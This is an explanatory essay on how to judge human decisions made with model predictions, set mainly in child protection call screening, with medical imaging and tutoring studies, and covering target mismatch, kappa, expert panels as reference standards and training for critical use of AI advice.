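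Accuracy on the model's target can't distinguish a worker who misjudged the family's future from one who was trying to do something other than predict it. It counts every departure from a correct prediction as an error. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, object for this reason to scoring workers on the model's target, which they say assumes that workers should learn to act as the model would. This slightly overstates the problem, because a worker who used the phone call to predict removals better than the model would get a higher score. But the measure does assume that she should be trying to predict removals.

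The interviews are limited evidence because they cover only 13 people at one agency, and the workers' accounts of their own decisions were not always reliable. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation, then switched from dismissal to investigation after seeing a high score while the researchers watched. The interviews also don't show that workers who focus on immediate safety judge it well. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a worker whose decisions don't match later removals was trying to predict removals and failed.

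### What experiments have left out

Few experiments have examined any of this. Guerdan and colleagues started from a survey of more than 100 experiments published between 2018 and 2021, added studies from 2022, and kept the 72 in which people made decisions with a model's predictions. Sixty-six of these (92 per cent) assumed that the model's target was the goal of the decision, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision had no effect on the outcome.

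The other six each relaxed one of these simplifications. Two studies on house prices gave people information that the model lacked. One looked at disagreement over what counts as a toxic comment, and one at selection bias in hiring. Two studied decisions about defendants in which people might care about other things besides the risk of re-arrest, such as the value of a defendant's freedom. No study varied the effect of the decision on the outcome or examined several of the problems at once. Guerdan and colleagues also found no experiment on how to distinguish justified scepticism about a model with the wrong target from a dislike of algorithms.

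The count stops in 2022, but the later experiments with birds, blurred images and hotel reviews also used tasks whose answers no participant could change. Such tasks are suitable for studying how people use advice when the answer is fixed, but applying the results to a child protection hotline causes problems. Training people to follow a model more closely could raise their accuracy on hotel reviews but teach hotline staff to ignore the reason for the call.

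### Telling people what the model lacks

One of the two house-price experiments, by Holstein and colleagues, tested whether people make better use of their own information when they are told the model lacks it. The researchers recruited 664 people online to estimate the sale prices of 24 houses in an American town. For each house, participants saw eight facts and the model's prediction. The model used only five of those facts. The researchers had withheld the three that individually predicted price best, which were the rating of the house's material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This lowered the model's accuracy from about 81 to 70 per cent.

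The first 12 houses were for practice, and participants learned the true price after each estimate. They got no feedback on the last 12, which the researchers used for the main results. One group received no prompt about the missing facts, a second saw one at the beginning, and a third saw it at the beginning and again with every house, with the three facts highlighted.

| Group | How much closer to the sale price than the model, on average |
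|---|---|
| No prompt | $17,466 |
| Prompt at the beginning | $15,560 |
| Prompt at the beginning and with every house | $20,226 |

All three groups did better than the model. The group that saw the prompt with every house did best, but neither prompted group was significantly more accurate than the group without prompts. Among people with little experience of browsing for homes, the single prompt made estimates slightly worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have made these people distrust the model without showing them how to correct for what it lacked.

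Repeated prompts did change how people reached their estimates. Experienced participants who otherwise tended to disregard the model now combined its prediction with the missing facts. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of material and finish. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed both changes.

One likely reason accuracy did not improve is that people in every group had already learned to use the bathrooms and the rating. They had only eight facts to consider, and the practice round showed them where the model went wrong. A call screener may have hundreds of pieces of information and does not learn the outcome straight after each decision, so prompts might help her more. But prompts might also lead her to count the same information twice. Heating type predicts price well on its own, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one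 percentage point because the other facts already carried most of the same information. Similarly, a screener who hears on the phone about a parent's arrest might raise her risk estimate without realising that the score already includes it.

In this experiment, the sale price was both the model's target and the goal, so a departure from the model that brought an estimate closer to the price was an improvement. The results support the view that people can use information a model lacks to correct it, but they do not show how to score a person who uses such information for a purpose that the target leaves out.

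### Why keep the target as the yardstick?

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to keep comparing decisions with the target. The county records it for its own purposes, the definition is the same for every worker, and an outsider with access to the data can repeat the calculation. An unwritten goal has none of these advantages. If a worker dismisses a referral with a score of 20 and the child later enters care, she can say that she was attending to immediate safety and saw no danger that day. She may be right, but she could say the same about any dismissal, so her explanation can't be used to tell good departures from the model from bad ones.

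The workers' own goal could be too narrow as well. If researchers judged staff only by immediate safety, they could not find out whether the county was right to add a longer-term prediction. Removal is also a serious event in a child's life, so if a team's decisions bore no relation to later removals, its managers would have reason to ask why, even if the team had other aims.

The argument from equal treatment is weaker than it looks, because defining removal the same way for everyone does not correct two distortions in using it to score workers. Workers score worse when their investigations lead to effective help, and better when nobody checks their dismissals.

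A researcher can keep the model's target and still test how far to trust it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which measures how wrong the recorded outcomes would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose two workers decide the same 100 referrals, and one matches the recorded outcome on 74 and the other on 70. If the record misrepresented the decision's goal in three of the referrals where they disagreed, and the lower-scoring worker had been right in all three, she would lead by 73 to 71. Reversing a gap of 30 referrals would take at least 16 such errors. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest checking results against several recorded outcomes instead of one. Other researchers use experienced workers' decisions as a substitute for the recorded outcome.

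The objection to unstated goals is much weaker if workers state their goals before anyone knows the outcome. Allegheny's existing procedure could serve this purpose, because staff who override the high-risk protocol have to write down why. Someone could check a note that a father is in jail and has no contact with the child, and could compare a note that there is no immediate danger with what happens to the family over the next few weeks. But the staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed found the notes tedious and rarely got a useful reply, and one saw "no point" in giving feedback on the tool. People have little incentive to write their reasons carefully if they expect nobody to act on them.

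## When is agreement with experienced decision-makers a fair test?

A researcher who doubts that the recorded outcome reflects what a decision was meant to achieve can ask what experienced workers would do with the same case. Experienced call screeners consider immediate danger to the child, which a record of later removals leaves out. They can also judge referrals that the county dismissed and never followed up.

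Researchers often ignore expert judgments when they have a recorded outcome. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, suggest that this is because researchers believe outcomes are more reliable and because having several experts assess every case is expensive.

### Turning several opinions into one answer

The simplest standard is one expert's decision, but a person who decides correctly is then marked wrong whenever the expert makes a mistake. Using the majority decision of a panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If five experts are each right on 80 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on about 94 per cent.

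Panels reach their answers in different ways. In *Automated detection of radiolucent foreign body aspiration on chest CT*, three radiologists read each scan separately and the majority decided; they discussed a scan only if all three differed. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three specialists read dental X-rays separately, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and voted if they still disagreed. The five clinicians in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* discussed every image until they were unanimous.

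In a discussion, one expert can point out something the others missed, but a confident or senior colleague can also persuade the others. The oral lesion study did not keep the clinicians' individual ratings, so nobody can tell which images were easy and which ones the clinicians disagreed about.

A researcher can also average the experts' probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disease at 60 per cent and two put it at 10 per cent. A majority thinks the disease is more likely than not, so a vote gives "yes", but the average is 40 per cent, which gives "no".

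Agreement with experts can also be an unfair test when they lack information that the person being judged has. The radiologists in the foreign body study did not know the patients' clinical history. A doctor who knew the history and used it well could disagree with such a panel and score lower as a result.

### Correcting for chance

Two workers can agree by chance, just as a screener and a model can. If an experienced worker and a new one each screen out 80 per cent of referrals and their decisions are unrelated, they will agree on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

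Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two workers actually agree on 80 per cent of referrals, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Bland uses the same percentages in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* to show why the correction matters. An observer who always answers "no" also agrees on 80 per cent of cases with someone who answers "no" 80 per cent of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 80 per cent, so kappa is 0.

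In the earlier example of ten referrals, kappa with the experts is 0.8 for worker Q, 0.2 for P and 0 for R. R matched the later record every time but agreed with the experts no more often than expected by chance.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, which makes it hard to interpret. If two people are each right on 90 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82 per cent however common a true "yes" is. By Bland's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the cases are truly "yes" but 0.39 if only one in ten is. On a scale that Bland cites, the first is "good" and the second "fair", although the two people are equally skilled in both. Comparing kappas from a hotline and an experiment with a different mix of cases is therefore risky.

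Kappa also falls when people agree about which families are most at risk but not about how many to investigate. If one worker dismisses 80 of 100 referrals and another dismisses 60, they can agree on at most 80 referrals, and their kappa cannot exceed 0.55.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 referrals, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a kappa of 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62.

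### When the experts disagree

A person's agreement with experts means little until the researcher knows how often the experts agree with each other. In an invented example, five experts decide 100 referrals:

| How the five experts split | Referrals | Chance that two of them agree | Highest possible agreement with one of them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 30 | 60% | 80% |
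| 3 to 2 | 20 | 40% | 60% |
| All referrals | 100 | 76% | 86% |

A worker who agrees with the individual experts on 80 per cent of referrals, on average, has not necessarily made mistakes on the other 20 per cent. Two experts agree with each other on only 76 per cent, on average, so she agrees with them more often than they agree among themselves. Nobody could average more than 86 per cent, because no decision can match every expert when they disagree.

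The worker could still match the majority on all 100 referrals. Measuring each expert against the majority slightly favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counts towards that majority. It is fairer to compare each expert with only the other experts.

Experts may disagree because a case is ambiguous or because they have different goals. One supervisor may think missing school is a reason to investigate, and another may not. If the researcher treats the majority vote as the correct answer in such a case, they are scoring workers on which side of a policy dispute they take.

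One remedy is to score people only on cases where the experts agree, which makes a different answer easier to interpret. But these cases tend to be clearer, so a high score on them is no evidence of good judgement on difficult ones.

### Finding agreement in old records

Because a county's records usually hold only one decision per referral, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement from decisions on similar referrals, in four steps:

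1. They fit a model that predicts the workers' past decisions from the administrative records.
2. They select the referrals where the model gives one decision a probability above 95 per cent and the worker did decide that way.
3. They remove referrals where the prediction depends too much on one or a few workers.
4. They train a new model, using the workers' decisions as the correct answers for the remaining consistent referrals and the recorded outcomes for all the others.

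The third step is necessary because the county does not assign calls at random. If one night-shift worker takes nearly all the calls of a certain kind and always investigates them, her habit could look like a consensus. The researchers use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one worker's past decisions had slightly more weight. They keep a referral if no worker has much influence on its prediction, or if several workers do and most of their influence moves it in the same direction.

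The method needs calibrated predictions, meaning that workers should have investigated about 95 per cent of the referrals to which the model gives a 95 per cent probability of investigation. It does not cover referrals where the model's prediction is uncertain. Workers may have disagreed on those, or agreed for reasons that are not in the records.

This rules out much of what experts know. If workers decide because of something the caller says, the administrative records alone will rarely predict their decision with 95 per cent certainty. The method is therefore better at detecting a goal that workers share than their use of private information. An example of a shared goal would be consistently sending someone to visit families with a history of drug abuse, even when removal is unlikely.

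The main assumption is that, on cases where experts decide consistently, their decisions match the goal more often than the recorded outcomes do. Otherwise, the new answers are no improvement. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption with past decisions alone.

### What the hotline's experts added

De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the method to 46,544 referrals that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it had a screening tool. The recorded outcome was removal from the home within two years. They also had two outcomes that they did not use for training: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the county offered the family services.

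The researchers compared five models by precision, the share of the highest-scoring referrals in which an outcome occurred. Comparing three of these models shows what the workers' decisions added: one predicted removal, one predicted the workers' decisions, and one used the combined answers. They consider the top 25 to 35 per cent of scores the most relevant, because the county can investigate about 40 per cent of calls and the call itself determines many of those investigations.

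The model of workers' decisions was much better than the removal model at picking out substantiated allegations and families who were offered services, but much worse at predicting removal. The combined model was nearly as good as the removal model at predicting removal and considerably better on the other two outcomes.

This is good evidence that experienced workers respond to risks that removal does not capture. But the county records all three outcomes only after an investigation, so the comparison provides no evidence about children whose referrals the county dismissed. Other child welfare staff decide whether to substantiate allegations and provide services, and they may share the screeners' views about which families need attention.

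### Where the experts' reading is the correct answer

In medicine, accuracy and agreement with experts are often the same measure. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* accepts experienced readers' diagnoses as a reference standard, especially for algorithms that detect abnormalities in images. A paper can then report that a doctor was "90 per cent accurate" when she agreed with a panel on 90 per cent of cases.

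In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

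The researchers combined three designs:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Read each patient once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions |
| 33 | 60 | Read each patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 35 | 50 | Read each patient first without the AI and then with it |

To establish the correct answers, five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience read every X-ray with the clinical history. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues chose this standard because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients, so a standard based on test results would have a selective labels problem. They also argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came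 closer to the combined opinion of several highly qualified experts.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18 per cent, but did not bring the radiologists closer to the panel on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

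Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds, in a separate experiment on AI recommendations, that people give the AI too little weight.

The radiologists came 4 per cent closer to the panel when they had the clinical history. The history may have improved their diagnoses, but the panel had also read it. People who see the same information as the panel may agree with the panel more often, even when that information is misleading.

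### A different panel, a different ranking

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison with other standards, including one that used the average reading of the other participants. The AI's rank changed a great deal:

| Correct answers set by | Radiologists less accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| The five specialists | 78% |
| The five specialists, clear cases only | 61% |
| Other participants who saw the X-ray only | 48% |
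| Other participants who also saw the clinical history | 43% |

The participants' answers matched the specialists' answers on about 89 per cent of readings. The other 11 per cent made enough difference that the AI did better than most radiologists when scored against the specialists' answers but worse than most when scored against the participants' answers. Whether most radiologists would have done better to copy the AI therefore depends on which group's answers are used as the standard.

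Neither standard is clearly better. The specialists have more experience with chest X-rays, but the participants' average included about 16 readings per case, compared with the specialists' five. Participants may also share habits that make their readings closer to one another's than to the AI's.

The paper's main findings depend less on this choice. Agarwal and colleagues report that showing people AI predictions and clinical history had similar effects under the alternative standards. An experiment may therefore reliably show whether an intervention helped, but not whether people should have followed the AI more.

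### Checking experts against a later test

The members of a panel can all be wrong about the same case. If five experts are each right on 80 per cent of cases and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right on only 80 per cent. Their kappa would be 1, so high agreement does not rule out shared mistakes.

Some medical researchers can check a panel's judgement against a later test. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of tumours on the surface of the eye, used laboratory examination of the tissue as its main standard. Three specialists also agreed on a diagnosis for each case before they knew the laboratory result. The researchers measure agreement with the laboratory and with the specialists separately, so they can see when an AI that disagrees with the specialists is right.

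A later test is often available only for some cases. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes labels based on tissue samples and agreement between two radiologists for malignant growths, but only on the radiologists' agreement for benign ones. The radiologists could consult biopsies from the following year, but a cancer that they both missed and nobody biopsied would still be labeled benign. If an AI detected that cancer, the detection would be counted as a false alarm.

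Even a definitive test can be an unfair standard for the person who made the decision. For example, a CT scan can reveal abnormalities that do not show up on an ordinary chest X-ray. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists used CT scans to decide which abnormalities were present, then judged whether each was reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. This helps separate a reader's mistakes from errors nobody could have avoided. However, the radiologists could see the CT scan when they made that judgement, and an abnormality is easier to spot when you know where it is.

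Child protection has no test that can confirm an expert's judgment the way a tissue sample can confirm a diagnosis. The closest substitute is to compare experts' decisions with several imperfect records, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with removals, substantiated allegations and services.

### Shared prejudice

Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice, and a person who shares it would then score well. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their method on this problem by simulating 20 experts who decide which emergency patients need priority. Some patients need priority but will not be admitted to hospital, so a model that predicts only admission misses them. The researchers then made the simulated experts biased against women.

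The table shows each model's AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who does not. The last column shows how much the women's selection rate fell relative to the men's when the researchers added consistent expert decisions to the recorded outcomes.

| Simulated bias | AUC, recorded outcomes only | AUC, with consistent decisions | Fall in women's relative selection rate |
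|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.816 | 10 points |
| All experts reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 | 19 points |
| One expert sees 95% of women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.801 | 21 points |
| All experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.602 | 59 points |

The method copes with the first three kinds of bias because the decisions are either too unpredictable to pass the 95 per cent threshold or too dependent on one expert. It fails when every expert is biased in the same way almost every time. Expert agreement alone does not provide these safeguards. If each expert rejects 80 per cent of the women who need priority, an ordinary majority vote would reject most of those women.

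De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the change in selection rates as a warning sign, because researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answers. The 59-point fall is a clear warning. But a 21-point fall occurred in a simulation where the method did no harm overall, so moderate changes are hard to interpret.

In the Allegheny data, at least one Black child was involved in 48.8 per cent of the top-scoring quarter of referrals under the removal model and 50.0 per cent under the combined model. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that adding the workers' decisions neither worsened nor reduced racial bias. The share among all referrals was 40.5 per cent, so the similarity between the two models does not show that either is fair. Using recorded outcomes instead would not solve the problem, because those can be biased too.

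### Experts who have worked with the model

If experts have already adopted the model's predictions as their own, agreement with experts also measures agreement with the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, and 12 per cent by the second year.

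Suppose a trainee accepts every flag, and a researcher tests her decisions against those radiologists' decisions. Her agreement with them on flagged scans would rise from 70 per cent at first to 88 per cent by the second year, even though her behaviour had not changed.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, in which case their later decisions are the better standard. They may also have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient mortality, which is compatible with both explanations.

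An AI can also influence the standard directly. A commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticises a study that compared an AI with radiologists and included the AI's own answer in the consensus. If four radiologists split evenly and the AI has the fifth vote, its answer becomes the consensus, so it is always counted as correct.

Researchers can avoid this by not showing the panel the model's output. The dental specialists did not see the AI's answers or one another's, and the two senior radiologists who set the standard in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* had no access to the AI's output. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead used decisions made before Allegheny introduced its tool.

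Both solutions are harder to apply at the Allegheny hotline today. Decisions from before August 2016 are free of the tool's influence, but they reflect the policies and caseloads of that time. A researcher could give current screeners test cases with the scores hidden, but screeners who have worked with the tool for years may have learned to look for whatever usually produces a high score.

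## Do trained novices come to disagree with the model where experienced workers do?

Experienced screeners may learn over years which of a model's recommendations to overrule. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested whether practice can teach novices this sooner, using a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. Participants practised making decisions with an AI model's predictions, faster than real work allows and with little at stake. After practising, novices came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers.

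Other researchers had tested such training against known correct answers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught online workers about an AI's mistakes before testing them. About half of the trained workers correctly identified the kind of case the AI got wrong, and their performance improved. But a hotline trainer has no equivalent set of correct answers, because the recorded outcome only partly reflects what screening is for.

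### Critical use

Kawakami and colleagues therefore propose a standard for how people decide. They call it critical use, which means weighing a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar child protection tool, describes two situations where it matters that the tool's inputs leave out the current allegation. A child with no history of child protection involvement may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation falls outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect.

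Suppose two workers dismiss the second child's referral. One has compared the allegation with the legal definition, while the other dislikes computers and overrules every high score. Both get the same result on all three measures for this referral, although only the first used the prediction critically. A worker can also use a prediction critically and still follow it, if she knows of no reason to depart from it.

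Kawakami and colleagues examined participants' written explanations of their decisions. Participants used narratives about the cases, which the model could not use, to learn when to rely on its predictions. These explanations are useful evidence because we can't tell from a count of matching decisions what people considered.

But people can write a plausible reason after deciding on other grounds, and the Allegheny interviews showed that workers' accounts of their decisions are not always reliable. A worker can also read a narrative carefully and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Critical use is therefore hard to score, and someone still has to judge whether the extra knowledge was relevant and whether the person weighed it reasonably.

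### What counts as a similar pattern?

Two groups can disagree with a model equally often without disagreeing with it on the same cases. For yes-or-no decisions, let n be the share of cases where a novice disagrees with the model, e the share where an experienced worker does, and k the share where both do. If both disagree with the model, they must have chosen the same answer, so:

Agreement between novice and experienced worker = 1 − n − e + 2k

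Suppose the experienced worker disagrees with the model on 30 of 100 referrals:

| Novice's disagreements with the model | Shared with the experienced worker | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 30 | 0 | 40% |
| 30 | 9 | 58% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% |

The third row shows the expected result for a novice who overrules the model on 30 referrals chosen at random. This novice disagrees with the model as often as the experienced worker does, but matches her decisions less often than the novice in the first row, who overrules the model only ten times. Training that only made novices more sceptical could therefore bring their rate of disagreement closer to the experts' while moving their decisions further from the experts'.

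A pattern of disagreement can also be more specific than an overall rate but less specific than case-by-case agreement. For example, novices and experienced workers might both overrule high scores more often than low ones, but for different families. The overlap k is the most useful figure for a county that wants new staff to make the same exceptions as experienced staff.

### Senior and junior screeners

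Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared experienced and newer staff at the Allegheny hotline itself. They studied 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those where the rules gave staff no choice. They classed screeners as senior if they handled at least 300 referrals before the county introduced the tool and at least 300 afterwards, and as junior if they started after its introduction and handled at least 300. They classed everyone else as temporary.

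| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Referrals | 11,680 | 9,803 | 7,253 |
| Average score shown | 13.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Rise in investigation rate per extra point of score, after adjustment | 0.78 points | 1.09 points | 0.71 points |

The last row gives the slope, which is the change in the investigation rate per point of score. Between otherwise similar referrals with scores of 1 and 20, the estimated difference in the investigation rate is about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones, so junior screeners' decisions were more closely aligned with the score. The difference between the two slopes, 0.31 percentage points per point of score, is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.58.

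Senior screeners also sent more families for investigation overall. In the same estimates, junior screeners' investigation rate was about 10 percentage points lower at a score of 1 and 4 points lower at 20. According to one summary sentence in the paper, junior screeners sent more families for investigation at a given score, but the regression table and the rest of the text contradict it.

Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the month, the supervisor, whether the caller was legally required to report, the number and type of allegations, the age, sex and number of the children and alleged perpetrators, and race. They could not adjust for what the screener heard on the phone, such as the caller's tone. Supervisors said they sometimes give more complex cases to experienced staff, which the similar average scores would not show.

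Some of the difference between junior and senior screeners could also come from when they worked. Until February 2019, a software fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so the screen often showed too low a score. In the paper's separate analyses of referrals about Black and white children, one extra point of score went with an increase in investigations of 0.6 percentage points between December 2016 and July 2018, and 1.9 percentage points after the repair. Staff who joined later would have handled more of their referrals after the repair. Adjusting for the month does not remove this problem, because it does not let the relationship between score and investigation change over time.

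The results for temporary staff also count against the idea that less experience means more reliance. Their slope was close to the senior screeners' and significantly lower than the junior screeners'. The temporary staff may have varied in experience, since the group included everyone who did not meet the other two definitions.

The fault also let the researchers test whether experience helped staff notice a wrong score. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Outside the mandatory protocol, a referral was about 14 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation if its score was too low than if the same score was correct. The increase was 13.8 points for senior screeners, 14.8 for junior ones and 14.0 for temporary ones, so experience made no measurable difference. Staff may have noticed that the score looked wrong, or they may have responded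 to the family's history without considering the score.

Cheng and Chouldechova say they cannot judge who decided better, because they lacked good records of actual maltreatment. Senior screeners may have departed from the score because they recognised dangers it did not reflect, or because they kept habits from before the tool. Junior screeners may have used the score well or deferred to it too much. They may also have relied more than senior screeners on the family history used in the model, which would align their decisions with the score even if it had no influence on them.

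### Novices who outscored experienced tutors

When an experiment scores people against an answer key, the result depends on who wrote the key. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 novices from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. All participants first read guidelines and examples. Under the guidelines, good praise recognises a student's effort and is specific about what the student did well.

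Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with it. In one of the four, participants saw only GPT-4's verdict. In the others they also saw highlighting, written reasons or both. The researchers chose the responses so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20, and made sure its first five verdicts were right so that early mistakes wouldn't discourage participants from relying on it.

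| Outcome | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Novices, no AI | Novices, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Agreement with the AI, calculated from the rows above | 70.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 84.4% |

Seeing the verdict raised agreement with the AI by about 6.5 percentage points among tutors and 11.5 among novices. The novices followed it more, including when it was wrong, and gained more accuracy because it was usually right. Their lead over the tutors was statistically significant in both conditions with highlighting, but not with the verdict alone (p = 0.10). Neither group reached the AI's accuracy of 80 per cent.

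By the traditional definitions, Chen and colleagues describe this as over-reliance by novices and under-reliance by experts. But even without seeing the AI's verdict, tutors made the same mistake as the AI in 51.6 per cent of the cases it got wrong. Seeing the verdict raised that figure by about 14 points overall and about 22 points for novices. Where the AI was right, seeing its verdict reduced tutors' errors. Nobody recorded tutors' first judgements before showing them the advice, so it is impossible to say how often they changed their minds.

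Which group is more accurate also depends on how often the AI is right. If each group kept following right and wrong verdicts at the rates in the table, tutors would be more accurate than novices when the AI was right less than about 57 per cent of the time.

Without AI, the tutors scored slightly below the novices. Their average age was 22, and professional tutors may have practical skills that this task doesn't measure. Two senior tutors had labelled the responses, with a kappa of 0.76 between them, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements, so accuracy in this study means agreement with a small group of experts. The novices did better on that measure partly by following an AI that the researchers had prompted with guidelines for effective praise and a few of the labelled examples.

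Following a model more closely can bring novices closer to experts when the model's answers are a good guide to the experts' answers. Training for critical use is meant for cases where experts have good reasons to disagree with the model.

### Training with a known diagnosis

In cancer diagnosis, researchers can check a novice's judgement against a later test. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees looked at CT scans and decided whether a lump in the lung was malignant. Laboratory examination of tissue after surgery confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change confirmed the benign lumps.

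The first experiment had 336 trainees. After a one-hour lecture, everyone attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Half of the trainees saw an AI's output during the workshop: an outline around the lump, the probability of cancer and seven measurements. Everyone then diagnosed 30 new scans, and half of each group had the AI's help with these. It was right on 25 of the 30. The four groups of 84 trainees had the following results:

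| AI available | Correct diagnoses | Cancers found | Correct by majority of three | Expected majority result if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 78.9% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 83.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The second row is the best evidence of learning, because these trainees diagnosed the new scans without AI and so had no advice to copy. They were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than trainees who had never seen AI advice (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3).

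Trainees who had the AI only during diagnosis found fewer cancers than unaided trainees, and were more accurate overall only because they raised far fewer false alarms. If missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, their decisions may have been worse despite their higher accuracy.

Including the AI in the workshop also changed how trainees used its advice. When working with the AI, trainees whose workshop had included it disagreed with its right answers less often than the other trainees did (15.5 against 22.8 per cent), and with its wrong answers about equally often (65.5 against 66.7 per cent).

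He, Li and colleagues also report that these trainees were better at rejecting wrong advice when "malignant" meant an AI probability of at least 95 per cent instead of 50. That result is doubtful, because the reported statistics imply that the stricter cutoff raises the number of scans counted as AI errors from five to 13. At least eight of the 13 must be cancers to which the AI gave a probability between 50 and 95 per cent. A trainee who saw "80 per cent" for one of these scans and diagnosed cancer would count as rejecting the AI's advice, although she had probably followed it.

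In the second experiment, with 240 trainees, one group used the AI for the first 15 scans but not the last 15. They were right on 87.7 per cent of the last 15, compared with 77.8 per cent for trainees who had never had the AI. They had learned from practice with its predictions, though predictions are not confirmed answers. A third group, which had seen only the outline and the probability during the workshop, scored 82.4 per cent without AI.

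The design shows that novices learned something relevant to the outcome, which is hard to show in child protection. But in this experiment the model predicted nearly the same thing that the diagnosis was meant to establish. A screener who practised the same way with Allegheny's scores might learn to predict removals, and could become worse at noticing what the scores leave out. The experiment also didn't compare trainees' decisions with radiologists' on the same scans, so it can't show whether trainees came to overrule the AI where experienced doctors would.

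Shared training can also lead people to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among three trainees is most accurate when they make different errors. In the group that had the AI only in the workshop, the vote was 6.4 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with unrelated errors, compared with 5.1 points for trainees who never saw the AI. The difference is small, but it means that agreement among trainees who took the same course is weaker evidence for their answer than it may seem.

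### Closer to the experts but no closer to the target

Suppose novices decide 100 referrals before training and 100 comparable ones after it. In each set, the model matches the later record on 75 referrals, and experienced workers overrule the model on 30.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Novices overrule the model | 10 referrals | 30 referrals |
| Experienced workers overrule it on the same referral | 5 | 24 |
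| Agreement with the model | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the target | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement with experts | 70% | 88% |

If half of the novices' disagreements with the model correct an error and the other half introduce one, the training brought them closer to experts without changing their accuracy on the target.

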